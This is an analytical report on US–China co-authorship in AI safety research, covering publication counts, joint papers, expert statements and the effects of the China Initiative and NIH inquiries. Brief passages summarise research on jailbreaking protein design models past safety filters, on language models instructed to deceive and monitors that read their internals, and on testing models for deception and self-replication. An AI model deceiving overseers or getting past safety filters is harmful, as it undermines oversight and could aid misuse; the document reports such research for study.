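The Almanac's totals and growth rates give a rough idea of how much faster Chinese growth could matter in safety research. If each country grew at a steady rate, the United States went from about 1,510 safety articles in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, and China from about 460 to 2,130. Now suppose that joint papers doubled from 100 to 200. The joint counts are invented, and the other figures follow from ETO's data:

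| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| US safety articles | 1,510 | 2,500 |
| Chinese safety articles | 460 | 2,130 |
| Joint papers | 100 | 200 |
| Joint share of US articles | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Joint share of Chinese articles | 22% | 9.4% |
| Joint papers relative to the geometric average | 12.0% | 8.7% |

Joint papers double, and intensity falls by more than a quarter.

The growth rates also show how fast joint papers had to increase for intensity to stay level, with no assumption about the years in between:

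$$\sqrt{1.66 \times 4.65} \approx 2.78$$

The number of joint safety papers had to grow 178% from 2019 to 2024, or about 23% a year, to keep intensity from declining in ETO's data. With slower growth, intensity would have declined even if no researcher in either country had stopped working with a partner.

Some of the Chinese growth may come from researchers who were never likely to work with Americans. When a field attracts hundreds of new groups, most will first collaborate with colleagues at home. The share of joint papers then falls because the field has grown, but observers can easily blame a visa rule or an investigation from the same years.

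### Chinese papers on frontier safety

ETO's broad definition includes much work on small models. Concordia AI, an organisation that tracks AI safety in China, keeps a much narrower count. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes a database of papers "with substantial contribution from Chinese authors" on frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. The database includes papers on misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and on robustness to deliberate attack. It excludes military AI, data security and the protection of model weights.

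The numbers have climbed quickly:

| Period | Chinese frontier safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 on average |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 on average |
| June 2025 | about 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports the last two figures from the edition that Concordia AI released in July 2026. Research groups often post papers around conference deadlines, so comparing one June with one April is less reliable than using the earlier averages. Still, the increase since 2024 is too large for timing to explain.

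These counts cover Chinese papers, and the published monthly totals don't separate the ones with foreign co-authors. The totals include at least some joint work, since the 2024 report mentions an international team with a professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

Concordia AI's rule for including papers also differs from the rule that defines a joint paper by its authors' addresses. The 2024 report lists the Chinese company ByteDance among its sources of safety research, but leaves ByteDance Research off a map of Chinese groups because the researchers involved were in the United States. A paper by that team alone could qualify for Concordia AI's database but count as American only in ETO's. The report also includes Microsoft Research Asia, the Chinese laboratory of an American company, among the key Chinese groups. Counting foreign co-authors in the database would require checking the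 addresses on each paper.

The 2024 report called a group "key" if one of its members was among the last two or three authors on at least three frontier safety papers, a position that usually goes to whoever guided the work. It found 11 such groups. The 2026 edition identified 28, of which 20 were at universities, according to EconoTimes, and Shanghai AI Lab contributed to roughly one paper in ten. If the threshold stayed the same, the number of Chinese groups that could sustain a joint project on frontier safety more than doubled in two years.

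Frontier papers are a small part of what ETO counts. There are fifteen a month, or 180 a year, compared with around 2,100 Chinese safety articles in 2024, an estimate that assumes steady growth. ETO's joint count is therefore a poor guide to collaboration on frontier models.

Later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones, because Concordia AI counts preprints and the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month in October 2026, as it announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). A large laboratory where one person submits everything will reach that limit sooner than a team spread over several institutions, whose members can take turns submitting. The limit could slightly raise the share of joint papers without any new collaboration.

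### Robustness and alignment

No published count compares joint papers on robustness with joint papers on alignment, but one analysis counts conference papers on each topic regardless of country. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, except NeurIPS 2026. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract and assigned 2,328 to AI safety. Papers on fairness, hallucinations and general reliability went into other categories, so this definition is much narrower than ETO's.

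The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 744 in 2025 (6.1%). In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 safety papers.

By WIRED's count, 2.7% of all NeurIPS papers in 2025 were joint US–China papers. At the same rate, about 20 of that year's 744 safety papers would be joint. The actual number could easily be half or twice that, because the rate comes from only one of the three conferences and covers every topic.

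Applied to individual topics, the same rate gives very small numbers:

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Joint papers if 2.7% were joint |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 18 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 12 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 8 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 8 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 1 or 2 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 0 |

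Only 12 joint papers on alignment and 8 on robustness are expected over eight years, so even a real difference in how readily the two countries collaborate on these topics would be hard to detect. A larger collection that included preprints and smaller conferences would help. Concordia AI's 2024 figures suggest that Chinese researchers are available as partners on both topics. Alignment was the most common topic among Chinese frontier safety papers, and Concordia AI describes the robustness work as strong.

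The mix of topics has also changed. Adversarial robustness was the largest area at these conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023. If robustness papers are joint more often than interpretability papers, the overall joint share would have dropped after 2022 even if the share within each topic had stayed the same. That drop would have coincided with several of the American restrictions.

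A near-zero count of joint papers on dangerous-capability evaluations would be weak evidence that politics keeps researchers apart. Only 55 conference papers on such evaluations appeared in eight years, so the ordinary rate of collaboration would produce only one or two joint papers. Bucknall and colleagues do see a moderate risk that joint evaluations in areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks would pass on sensitive knowledge, which is a plausible reason for governments to discourage them.

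## Who writes joint safety papers, and what they contain

A joint paper can report an experiment run by a few university researchers or present a research agenda endorsed by a hundred experts. A database counts both equally unless its definition of safety research excludes agendas, as ETO's does. The agendas get most of the attention, but the experiments are much better evidence that American and Chinese researchers still do safety research together.

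### Technical papers

At least one joint paper on biological risk exists, although at the ordinary rate of collaboration the leading machine-learning conferences would have had none. Researchers at Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zhejiang University, Stanford and Princeton wrote *SafeProtein* in 2025 to test protein foundation models. These models learn from large numbers of known proteins and can propose new ones, which helps drug designers but might also help someone who wants a toxin. The team built a test set of 429 toxins and viral proteins and tried to get models such as ESM3 and DPLM2 to reproduce them despite safety filters. The attacks succeeded up to 70% of the time, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, though the typical rate was presumably lower. Reproducing a known toxin on a computer shows only that a safeguard failed, since an attacker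 would still have to make the protein in a laboratory.

*SafeProtein* both evaluates dangerous capabilities and tests robustness to deliberate attack. Concern about sharing sensitive knowledge did not stop these five universities from working together, but one paper can't show how many others that concern prevented.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, a July 2025 paper from Hangzhou Dianzi University and Case Western Reserve University, in Ohio, is closer to alignment. It examines what happens inside a language model when someone tells it to deceive. If the model's internal state still separates true from false while its answer does not, a monitor that reads the internal state could catch the lie. If the internal state changes too, such a monitor is less useful.

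Both papers come from a selection of 13 technical papers by Chinese researchers, mostly from June to September 2025, in the same newsletter. Nine of the 13 list only Chinese institutions, and one has a partner in Singapore. The newsletter gives only the lead institution, Shanghai AI Lab, for the remaining paper, so it could be a third joint paper. Two out of 13 is 15%, which falls within the 6% to 19% range implied by the previous section's estimate of the joint share of Chinese safety papers. This is weak support for the estimate because the editors chose papers for their interest, and even in a random sample, two out of 13 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 45%.

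Many of these partnerships probably begin with a Chinese researcher who studied or worked in the United States, since Xie and Freeman found that such careers are common. This is an inference, because papers list their authors' addresses but not how the authors met.

Some joint papers require little. An older example is *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field by authors at Peking University, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the University of Southern California. Its contact address is for an alignment group at Peking University, which suggests the work was organised from Beijing.

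"AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" divides the field into forward alignment, which means training a system to behave as intended, and backward alignment, which means checking whether it does and governing it accordingly. It also proposes robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as four goals for an aligned system. A shared framework can help later researchers compare results across countries. Export controls and visa limits hinder a survey less than they hinder a joint experiment, because co-authors can write their parts in their own countries without sharing computers, data or model weights.

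### Microsoft Research Asia and other hard cases

Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in China, writes many papers with universities. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 20,549 papers published from 2010 to 2023 at AAAI and IJCAI, two large AI conferences. They took affiliations from the PDFs because publication databases often miss these conferences or omit affiliations. They found 1,919 papers with both company and academic authors. Microsoft Research Asia took part in 612, more than any other company laboratory, followed by Alibaba with 544 and Microsoft's American research arm with 407.

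Yamauchi and Katsurai treat the laboratory as Chinese, as do Concordia AI and any database that goes by addresses. Assigning it to its parent company's country would move papers in both directions:

| Where the authors work | Counted by address | Counted by parent company |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research Asia and Tsinghua | Chinese only | Joint |
| Microsoft Research Asia and Stanford | Joint | American only |
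| Microsoft Research Asia and Microsoft's US laboratories | Joint | American only |

The first row probably describes most of the 612 papers, since Chinese universities dominate the academic side of the data. The 612 papers are 3.0% of everything the two conferences published over those years, and joint papers were 2.7% of NeurIPS in 2025, so the decision about one laboratory could matter about as much as all the other joint papers together. The comparison is rough because the conferences and years differ and the 612 papers cover all of AI, not just safety.

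Neither rule suits every restriction. A visa limit affects Chinese staff at Microsoft Research Asia much as it affects staff at Tsinghua, but a sanctions list that names Chinese organisations may not cover an American company's subsidiary. Microsoft Research Asia and Stanford could therefore continue a joint safety project under measures that would end the same project at a listed Chinese university.

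The laboratory was the most frequent company partner in every year the study tabulates from 2011 to 2017. Alibaba overtook it in 2019 and 2021, but the laboratory returned to first place in 2023. It was therefore still working with universities five years after the main American restrictions began.

Researchers can also make the simpler mistake of assigning an institution to the wrong country. Yamauchi and Katsurai report that nine of the ten busiest universities are Chinese, but one of the nine, Nanyang Technological University, is in Singapore. The same mistake in a count of joint papers would make US–Singapore papers look like US–China papers.

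Small organisations cause the opposite problem. Software failed to match 3,173 of the study's 25,581 distinct affiliation entries to a registry of research institutions, and the researchers had to classify those separately. A registry could miss an organisation like Concordia AI, a social enterprise registered in Beijing. Its research manager, Duan Yawen, co-authored *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents the technical and safety features of AI agents already in use. AI Safety in China reports that FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability, accepted the paper for 2026. A database that doesn't recognise Concordia AI would record no Chinese institution for Duan, so her contribution would not make the paper count as joint, even with American co-authors.

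### Expert reports and statements

Authors, advisers and signatories take on different obligations, and the best-known texts with both American and Chinese names mix the three roles.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) is a joint US–China paper by affiliation. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Its authors include Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue of Tsinghua, Qiqi Gao of East China University of Political Science and Law, four computer scientists at UC Berkeley and a researcher at the RAND Corporation. As ordinary co-authors, they endorse the paper's argument, but they have not promised to run any research together.

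*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) required less work from most contributors. A planning committee of eight, including two members from Tsinghua and three from American universities, prepared a draft, sent it to everyone at a conference in Singapore that April, and revised it over several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the conference. The individual contributors include 13 people at Chinese organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the US Entity List.

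The contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers. They agreed on what deserves research, but none of them committed to funding or doing it. Song and colleagues expect rivals to share an interest in some of this research, much as Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share information on aviation safety. Their examples for AI are verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations.

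The Chinese part in the project grew in 2026:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members from Chinese organisations | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| Writing coordinators from Chinese organisations | 0 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| Chinese companies with a contributor | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |

Casper and Mindermann were lead writers with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, so people at an American university and a Chinese organisation drafted the text together. This is closer to joint authorship than the 2025 arrangement, but it brought no additional obligations. In the organisers' own edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) repeat that contributors speak only for themselves.

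The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists organised by the Safe AI Forum, mainly produces signed statements. Four people from China signed the first statement. All four also signed the next two, along with nine others in Beijing and eight in Venice. Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of UC Berkeley signed all three. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists Xue, Yao, Dan Hendrycks of the US Center for AI Safety and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun among the signatories in Shanghai. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao, Zhang and Russell signed again in London.

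| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing systems that copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety assurances from developers, and money for safety and verification research |
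| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, 2026 | Coordinated prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Nearly all of these demands concern what governments and AI developers should do. A few signatories work for developers, including the chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, who signed in Beijing, and an Anthropic researcher, who signed in Venice. These signatories were in effect making demands of their own employers, but as individuals they could not commit those companies to act.

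The roles differ most in the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which is meant to summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI without recommending policies. More than 30 people wrote it. Many work at American institutions such as Stanford, MIT and Princeton, and one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, works for a Chinese organisation. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers, as were Russell and several other Americans.

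Governments also nominated people to an advisory panel that gave technical feedback. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, which declined to back this edition after supporting the first. Panel members promise to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. That is about the most specific personal commitment connected with any of these texts. Neither panel members nor the writers have to agree with everything in the report, because Bengio, as chair, has final responsibility for its content.

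The preprint listing for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) hides these differences by putting writers, advisers and panel members in one list of authors. Yao, Zhang and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are listed alongside the writers. A database would record several Chinese authors, although only one person on the writing team was from a Chinese organisation.

Much the same people also produced these texts, so they are not independent signs of collaboration. Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang took part in the *Science* article, both editions of the Singapore Consensus, the dialogues and the safety report. Yao took part in all of these except the first edition of the Singapore Consensus. If a handful of senior scientists stopped travelling to these meetings, most joint work of this kind could end at once, without affecting the thousands of researchers who write ordinary papers.

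### Whether research cooperation intensified

Yaqi Li argues that US–China cooperation on AI governance research "intensified" under the second Trump administration while cooperation between the governments broke down. Li makes this argument in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus prize essay on a UC San Diego site. Li defines research cooperation as jointly producing technical knowledge, shared vocabulary and risk assessments.

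Li's account of governments mostly holds up. Xi Jinping spoke of good prospects for cooperation on AI when he met Donald Trump in late 2025, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing it, according to AI Safety in China. The United States also called a new UN scientific panel on AI an overreach of the organisation's mandate. It sent only working-level officials to an international AI meeting in summer 2026, where it emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. But some of the breakdown is older than Li suggests, since the two governments had last held their dialogue on AI in May 2024, when Joe Biden was still president.

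The evidence that research cooperation intensified is weaker. For that to be true, there should be more of it after January 2025 than before, and most of Li's examples don't show an increase:

- The International Dialogues on AI Safety met three times in the 15 months before Trump's inauguration and twice in the 16 months after it.
- The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have held 12 rounds of talks since October 2019, or roughly two a year. Li gives the total but not the dates, so it is unclear whether the pace changed.
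- Brookings and Tsinghua first published their glossary of AI terms in August 2024, under Biden, and updated it in January 2026.
- The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote one report with Concordia AI in August 2024 and another, with an Oxford group, in March 2025.

The Singapore Consensus is better evidence for Li's claim, because it began in 2025 and Chinese participants had a larger role in its second edition. But Li calls the 88 people named in the first edition co-signatories, when most of them had commented on a draft written by others. Workshops also lend the claim some support. Concordia AI, Carnegie, Tsinghua and two Oxford groups held one on AI crises in Shanghai in July 2025 and another alongside the Munich Security Conference in 2026.

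In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, an article on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao (2026), who is closer to the talks, makes the more modest claim that unofficial dialogues between experts have "continued quietly". The evidence Li presents supports "continued" better than it supports the stronger claim.

Li's explanation for this resilience is plausible. Private foundations such as Berggruen and Minderoo pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and universities and independent organisations can hold such meetings without a diplomatic agreement. But the explanation doesn't extend to technical research, which may depend on federal grants, student visas and export-controlled chips. The dialogues don't depend on most of these, so their survival is weak evidence of whether experiments survived too.

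Li also notes that Western researchers writing a policy paper with a Chinese co-author may wonder whether the co-author's position is independent or reflects the state's. This should matter less for a technical result, which other researchers can check by repeating the experiment. Technical papers would therefore be easier to produce jointly than statements if trust were the main obstacle, and harder if the main obstacles were money, visas and equipment. The steady run of statements fits the second possibility better, although organisers have strong reasons to publicise statements, and nobody publicises ordinary technical papers in the same way.

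### Whether shared statements lead to shared experiments

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and AI companies. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Although the paper is about cooperation between the two countries, none of its eight authors gives an address in China. The team had researchers who read both languages, so it could do the work without a Chinese partner. The overlap shows only that the two sides could find topics to work on together.

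The same gap appeared in Shanghai in July 2025, when scientists from both countries signed a statement about AI risks but the detailed work on measuring those risks came only from the Chinese side. Within days of the dialogue there, two Chinese organisations, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, released a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. An accompanying technical report tested 18 leading models against the framework's warning signs. The risks included deception and self-replication, which the dialogue's participants had discussed or had wanted to rule out in earlier statements.

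Meetings can still lead to technical work, since people who trust each other are more likely to start a project. Yang Yaodong, who heads an alignment laboratory at Peking University, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads an alignment group at MIT, both signed the Beijing statement. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum took a delegation to Tsinghua for a seminar with AI researchers. The Venice signatories had urged states to treat safety as an area for academic and technical cooperation, which suggests they thought there was too little of it.

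Researchers could use co-authorship records to test whether dialogues between American and Chinese scientists lead to joint research. They could count the joint papers from every American and Chinese signatory's laboratory before and after the signatories' first shared meeting, then compare the change with that at similar laboratories whose heads never attended. A larger rise at the signatories' laboratories would be some evidence that dialogues lead to research, although people who already want to work together may also be more likely to attend.

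The known technical papers show little sign of such a link so far. Researchers at Hangzhou Dianzi and Case Western Reserve wrote about deception in language models, one of the main subjects of the Shanghai statement, but neither university is among the listed participants in the dialogues or the Singapore Consensus.

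## The China Initiative and the investigations of grant holders

The investigations that began in 2018 mostly concerned information that scientists had left off their grant forms. Scientists could still legally write papers with colleagues in China, usually even with federal money. But a professor who also held a post in China, or received research funds from there, could lose a grant or a job for failing to report it. Afterwards, scientists with Chinese co-authors fell somewhat behind comparable scientists without them. The most reliable estimates cover biomedicine or science as a whole, and none covers AI separately, let alone AI safety.

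### What the investigators looked for

On 20 August 2018, NIH director Francis Collins sent US universities an open letter asking them to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. The NIH also contacted universities about particular scientists, most of whom had not reported foreign resources on federal grants. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that the known cases covered at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions by July 2021. About 90% of the cases involved China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation.

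The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop economic espionage, but only a small share of its cases included espionage charges. Many concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that a researcher with federal funding had not disclosed Chinese posts or income (Aghion, Antonin et al., *Scientific Isolation?*, 2025). MIT Technology Review counted 162 defendants charged in 77 cases (cited in Flynn, Glennon et al., *Building a Wall Around Science*, 2024). About two dozen academic scientists, most of Chinese origin, faced charges, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*.

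Those figures are for charges rather than convictions, and some of the academic cases failed. The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

Scientists and civil-rights advocates accused the Justice Department of ethnic profiling. H. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, instead argued in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that investigators had found too little illegal activity to justify the programme, and little or no evidence that trade secrets had reached China early. On 23 February 2022 the department, by then under the Biden administration, announced the programme's formal end and a broader strategy against threats from hostile states. Xie, Lin and colleagues argue in *Caught in the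 Crossfire* (2022) that the programme continued in substance after the department dropped the name.

The NIH inquiries outlasted the China Initiative, which ended in February 2022. *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the politics of health research, quotes a later NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledging after six years of inquiries that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues. Peng's *Science in the crosshairs* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Congress was discussing a ban on using federal research funds for work with certain Chinese organisations. Because the pressure continued in other forms, researchers can't treat February 2022 as its end and look for a rebound in joint papers after that date.

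### Working through the NIH estimate

Jia and colleagues ask whether American life scientists with Chinese co-authors did worse after 2018 than those with co-authors elsewhere abroad. They use difference-in-differences:

1. They find scientists who led at least two biomedical papers in 2010–2014, treating the last author and any corresponding author as leaders. They keep those whose latest paper before Collins's letter still carried a US address.
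2. They sort these scientists by past co-authors. The China-linked group has 35,140 people who wrote at least one paper with someone in China in 2010–2014. The comparison group has 78,086 people who wrote with someone in another foreign country, and with nobody in China up to 2018.
3. They count each person's papers, and the citations to those papers, in 2015–2018 and again in 2019–2021.
4. They compare how much the two groups changed.

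The averages already show most of the result:

| Citations to a scientist's papers from one year | 2015–2018 | 2019–2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China-linked group | 383.8 | 147.4 | −61.6% |
| Comparison group | 114.0 | 47.9 | −58.0% |

Average citations fall steeply in both groups because newer papers have had less time to collect them. If the China-linked group's average had fallen by the same proportion as the other group's, it would have been about 161 in the second period. It was 147, or 8.6% lower. Jia and colleagues estimate a 10.5% loss after comparing each scientist with their own earlier record and adjusting for past productivity, NIH funding and Asian heritage.

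The number of biomedical papers fell by only 2.1%, which is about one fewer paper every eight years for someone publishing at the China-linked group's average rate. But the scientists' papers were cited less. Jia and colleagues can't tell whether the papers were weaker or other scientists had become reluctant to cite them.

The two groups' citations followed similar trends before 2019, which supports a causal interpretation. The choice of comparison group is weaker. Scientists with any co-author in China count as China-linked, even if they also have co-authors in other countries. This puts widely connected, prolific scientists in the China-linked group, which already published almost twice as many papers a year (5.9 against 3.0). Their citations might have followed a different trend from 2019 anyway. Reweighting the groups to match on past output gives almost the same result, but it can correct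 only for differences recorded in the data.

The 214 scientists in the known cases equal about 0.6% of the China-linked group, too few to explain the gap. Citations also fell about as much at universities with no publicly known investigation as at those with one. Jia and colleagues therefore point to a chilling effect, in which people change their behavior to avoid being investigated. They interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom had worked with China or planned to. Some said they could technically keep both their federal grants and their Chinese partners, but that any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them had almost completely shut down the laboratory.

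Overall, Asian and non-Asian scientists in the China-linked group lost citations at about the same rate. For papers with NIH funding, however, the loss was roughly 14% for Asian scientists and 8% for the others. That fits the interviews, in which scientists of Chinese heritage felt the pressure more strongly.

### Researchers in China, doctoral students and a survey

Three other studies look at different groups:

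| Study | Group | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied heavily on US co-authors | 17,858 who relied heavily on European co-authors | 6% fewer citations and 9% fewer papers in top journals |
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese doctoral students | Other doctoral students | 15% less likely to enrol at a US university |
| Xie and colleagues | 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities | None | 72% do not feel safe as academic researchers |

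Aghion and colleagues selected both of their groups by the same rule, which avoids the imbalance between groups in the NIH study. Everyone in the sample relied heavily on co-authors from one region in 2008–2012 and had none from the other. The two groups published at similar rates before 2018, and the number of papers changed little afterwards.

The study's citation result is less reliable because, in a test of the years before 2018, the two groups' citations were already moving differently. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The result for papers in top journals passes the same test, so its 9% figure is more reliable than the 6% for citations. The study's design also can't separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of the NIH inquiries, which started three months earlier, and it treats all the American restrictions of 2018 as one event.

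Aghion and colleagues also estimate that China lost about 20% of its top-journal papers by 2021. This estimate is much less reliable because it assumes that US policy caused the whole fall in American co-authorship since 2017, and that other Chinese researchers suffered in the same proportion as the heavily exposed ones.

Flynn and colleagues find that as US–China tensions rose, ethnically Chinese graduates of US institutions became 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The study dates the rise in tensions from 2016, when Donald Trump was running for president, and its data end in 2019. It takes students' histories from CVs on ORCID, a site where researchers post their records, and infers ethnicity from names.

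They also find that Chinese papers cited American work less after 2016. The American share of their references fell by about 6.5% relative to the British share, and by about 10% for recent work. American papers did not cite Chinese work any less.

The China Initiative started in late 2018, so it can't have caused the whole decline if enrolment and citations began to fall in 2016. This makes the study less useful for judging the programme. General political hostility may have mattered as much as any investigation. The study's CVs come from people who chose to post them and who tend to publish more than average.

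Xie and colleagues measured fear in a survey from December 2021 to March 2022. Among respondents who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of all respondents, 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Of the 445 who intended to avoid grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% worried that their work with China would put them under suspicion.

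The percentages are probably too high. Xie and colleagues ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which scholars founded in response to the Chen case, and frightened people had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues warn of bias in that direction. Anti-Asian hostility also adds to the fear, since 83% of respondents had been insulted outside work in the past year. A separate 2021 survey by Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li did include a comparison group. Flynn and colleagues report that 50.7% of ethnically Chinese scientists in that survey had considerable fear of US government surveillance, compared with 11.7% of others.

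### Four ways to lose a joint paper

A scientist worried about an investigation can respond in several ways, and databases record them differently:

| Response | Likely effect on the count of joint papers |
|---|---|
| Start no new projects with partners in China | Falls, but only after current projects are published |
| End a current project | Falls sooner |
| Stop printing a Chinese address | Can fall at once, even if the research continues |
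| Move to China | Can rise, if the scientist keeps working with former US colleagues |

The evidence is strongest for a decline in new partnerships. In Aghion and colleagues' sample, researchers' chance of publishing with a new US co-author in a given year fell by about 2 percentage points, from 24%, relative to the comparison group's chance of publishing with a new European one. These researchers replaced the missing partners with co-authors from other countries, but their co-authors were on average slightly less accomplished than before. They also became more likely to publish with long-standing US co-authors, though this finding is less certain because the two groups were already diverging on this measure before 2018.

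The total drop in top-journal papers was also about four times what the American authors' share of the lost papers would imply. For a team of four, losing its one American member therefore reduced output by about one whole paper.

Aghion and colleagues report that in Lee and Li's survey of 1,949 researchers at leading US universities, 16% of those with recent research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason, given by 61% of those who did so, was a wish to keep their distance because of the China Initiative. Together these figures suggest that about one in ten scientists with recent China-related research ended or suspended a collaboration for that reason. However, people can misremember their motives, and the pandemic was also interrupting projects in 2021.

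Papers led by someone with both a US and a Chinese address fell from 2018 onwards, and more sharply than papers led from China alone. Wagner and Cai (2022), in *Changes in co-publication patterns*, also find that a smaller share of US–China papers had dual-country authors in 2021 than in 2018. Some of these people may only have stopped listing their second address. Investigations into undisclosed ties give scientists a reason to report everything on grant forms, but also to leave a second address off public papers.

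American policy may not be the only cause of the decline. Aghion and colleagues find a similar pattern among corresponding authors with addresses in both China and Europe. They also get nearly the same productivity results when they exclude researchers with a second address in the US, so a drop in the number of researchers listing one does not explain the productivity losses.

Departures from the United States have affected fewer people so far. Jia and colleagues find some sign that China-linked scientists became more likely to leave after 2018, but too few left to change their main result. Xie and colleagues tracked the addresses on 2.3 million papers and found that returns to China had been rising for years. Among experienced scientists, returns in 2018 were already three to four times the 2005–2010 level. They rose faster afterwards, but the study has no comparison group, so it can't separate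 the effect of the China Initiative from that of better jobs and funding in China.

One of their examples is Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer-vision centre at UCLA, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and later headed Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. If a scientist like Zhu keeps writing with former students in California after moving, those papers now count as joint rather than American, while papers with colleagues in Beijing no longer count as joint. A wave of returns could therefore raise or lower the number of joint papers, at least until the old ties fade.

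Flynn and colleagues estimate that about 5,760 doctoral students from China did not come to the United States between 2016 and 2019, and this loss may matter more in the long run. Many partnerships probably begin with such students, so the effect on joint papers would appear years later, after the data in all four studies end.

### Separating the investigations from the pandemic

Travel between the United States and China collapsed in 2020, less than two years after the China Initiative began, so the pandemic could explain some of these losses.

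Europe is the most useful comparison because China's border closures also cut it off from European laboratories, so the pandemic alone would probably have reduced China's co-authorship with both the United States and Europe. Wagner and Cai find that US–China papers fell from 2.71% of the world's publications in 2019 to 2.36% in 2021. The share China wrote with the EU and Britain kept growing, though more slowly in 2021.

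Wagner and Cai also argue that the fall began in 2019, before the pandemic, but this is less clear. The US–China share of internationally co-authored papers rose until 2019 and first dropped in 2020. Some of that drop probably reflects earlier decisions, but the dates alone can't show whether the fall began before the pandemic.

The pandemic affects the other studies to differing degrees. Flynn and colleagues avoid it because their data stop in 2019. Jia and colleagues find that the gap opened in 2019, and removing papers about COVID-19 does not change their result. However, their average effect includes 2020 and 2021, when Chinese lockdowns could have hurt scientists with Chinese partners more than those with partners elsewhere. Aghion and colleagues face a similar problem with closures outside China, since American and European laboratories may have closed for different lengths of time.

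The pandemic probably enlarged some of these estimates, but it is unlikely to have produced them all.

### Whether the findings apply to AI

A biomedical laboratory may need a large grant for years, while a small team can write many kinds of AI paper with modest computing resources and no federal money. If the investigations did harm mainly by making researchers afraid of losing grants, they should have harmed AI research less. Jia and colleagues find a similar pattern across fields. In fields where the share of NIH-funded papers was 14 percentage points higher, the estimated loss of citations was about 2.7 points larger.

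But they find a steeper pattern for collaboration itself. Where the share of US–China papers was only 4 points higher, the loss was 6 points larger. Computer science has one of the highest US–China shares in Wagner and Cai's data, so by this pattern AI should have had a larger loss. Both patterns come from scientists who mainly work in biomedicine, though, and may not hold for AI.

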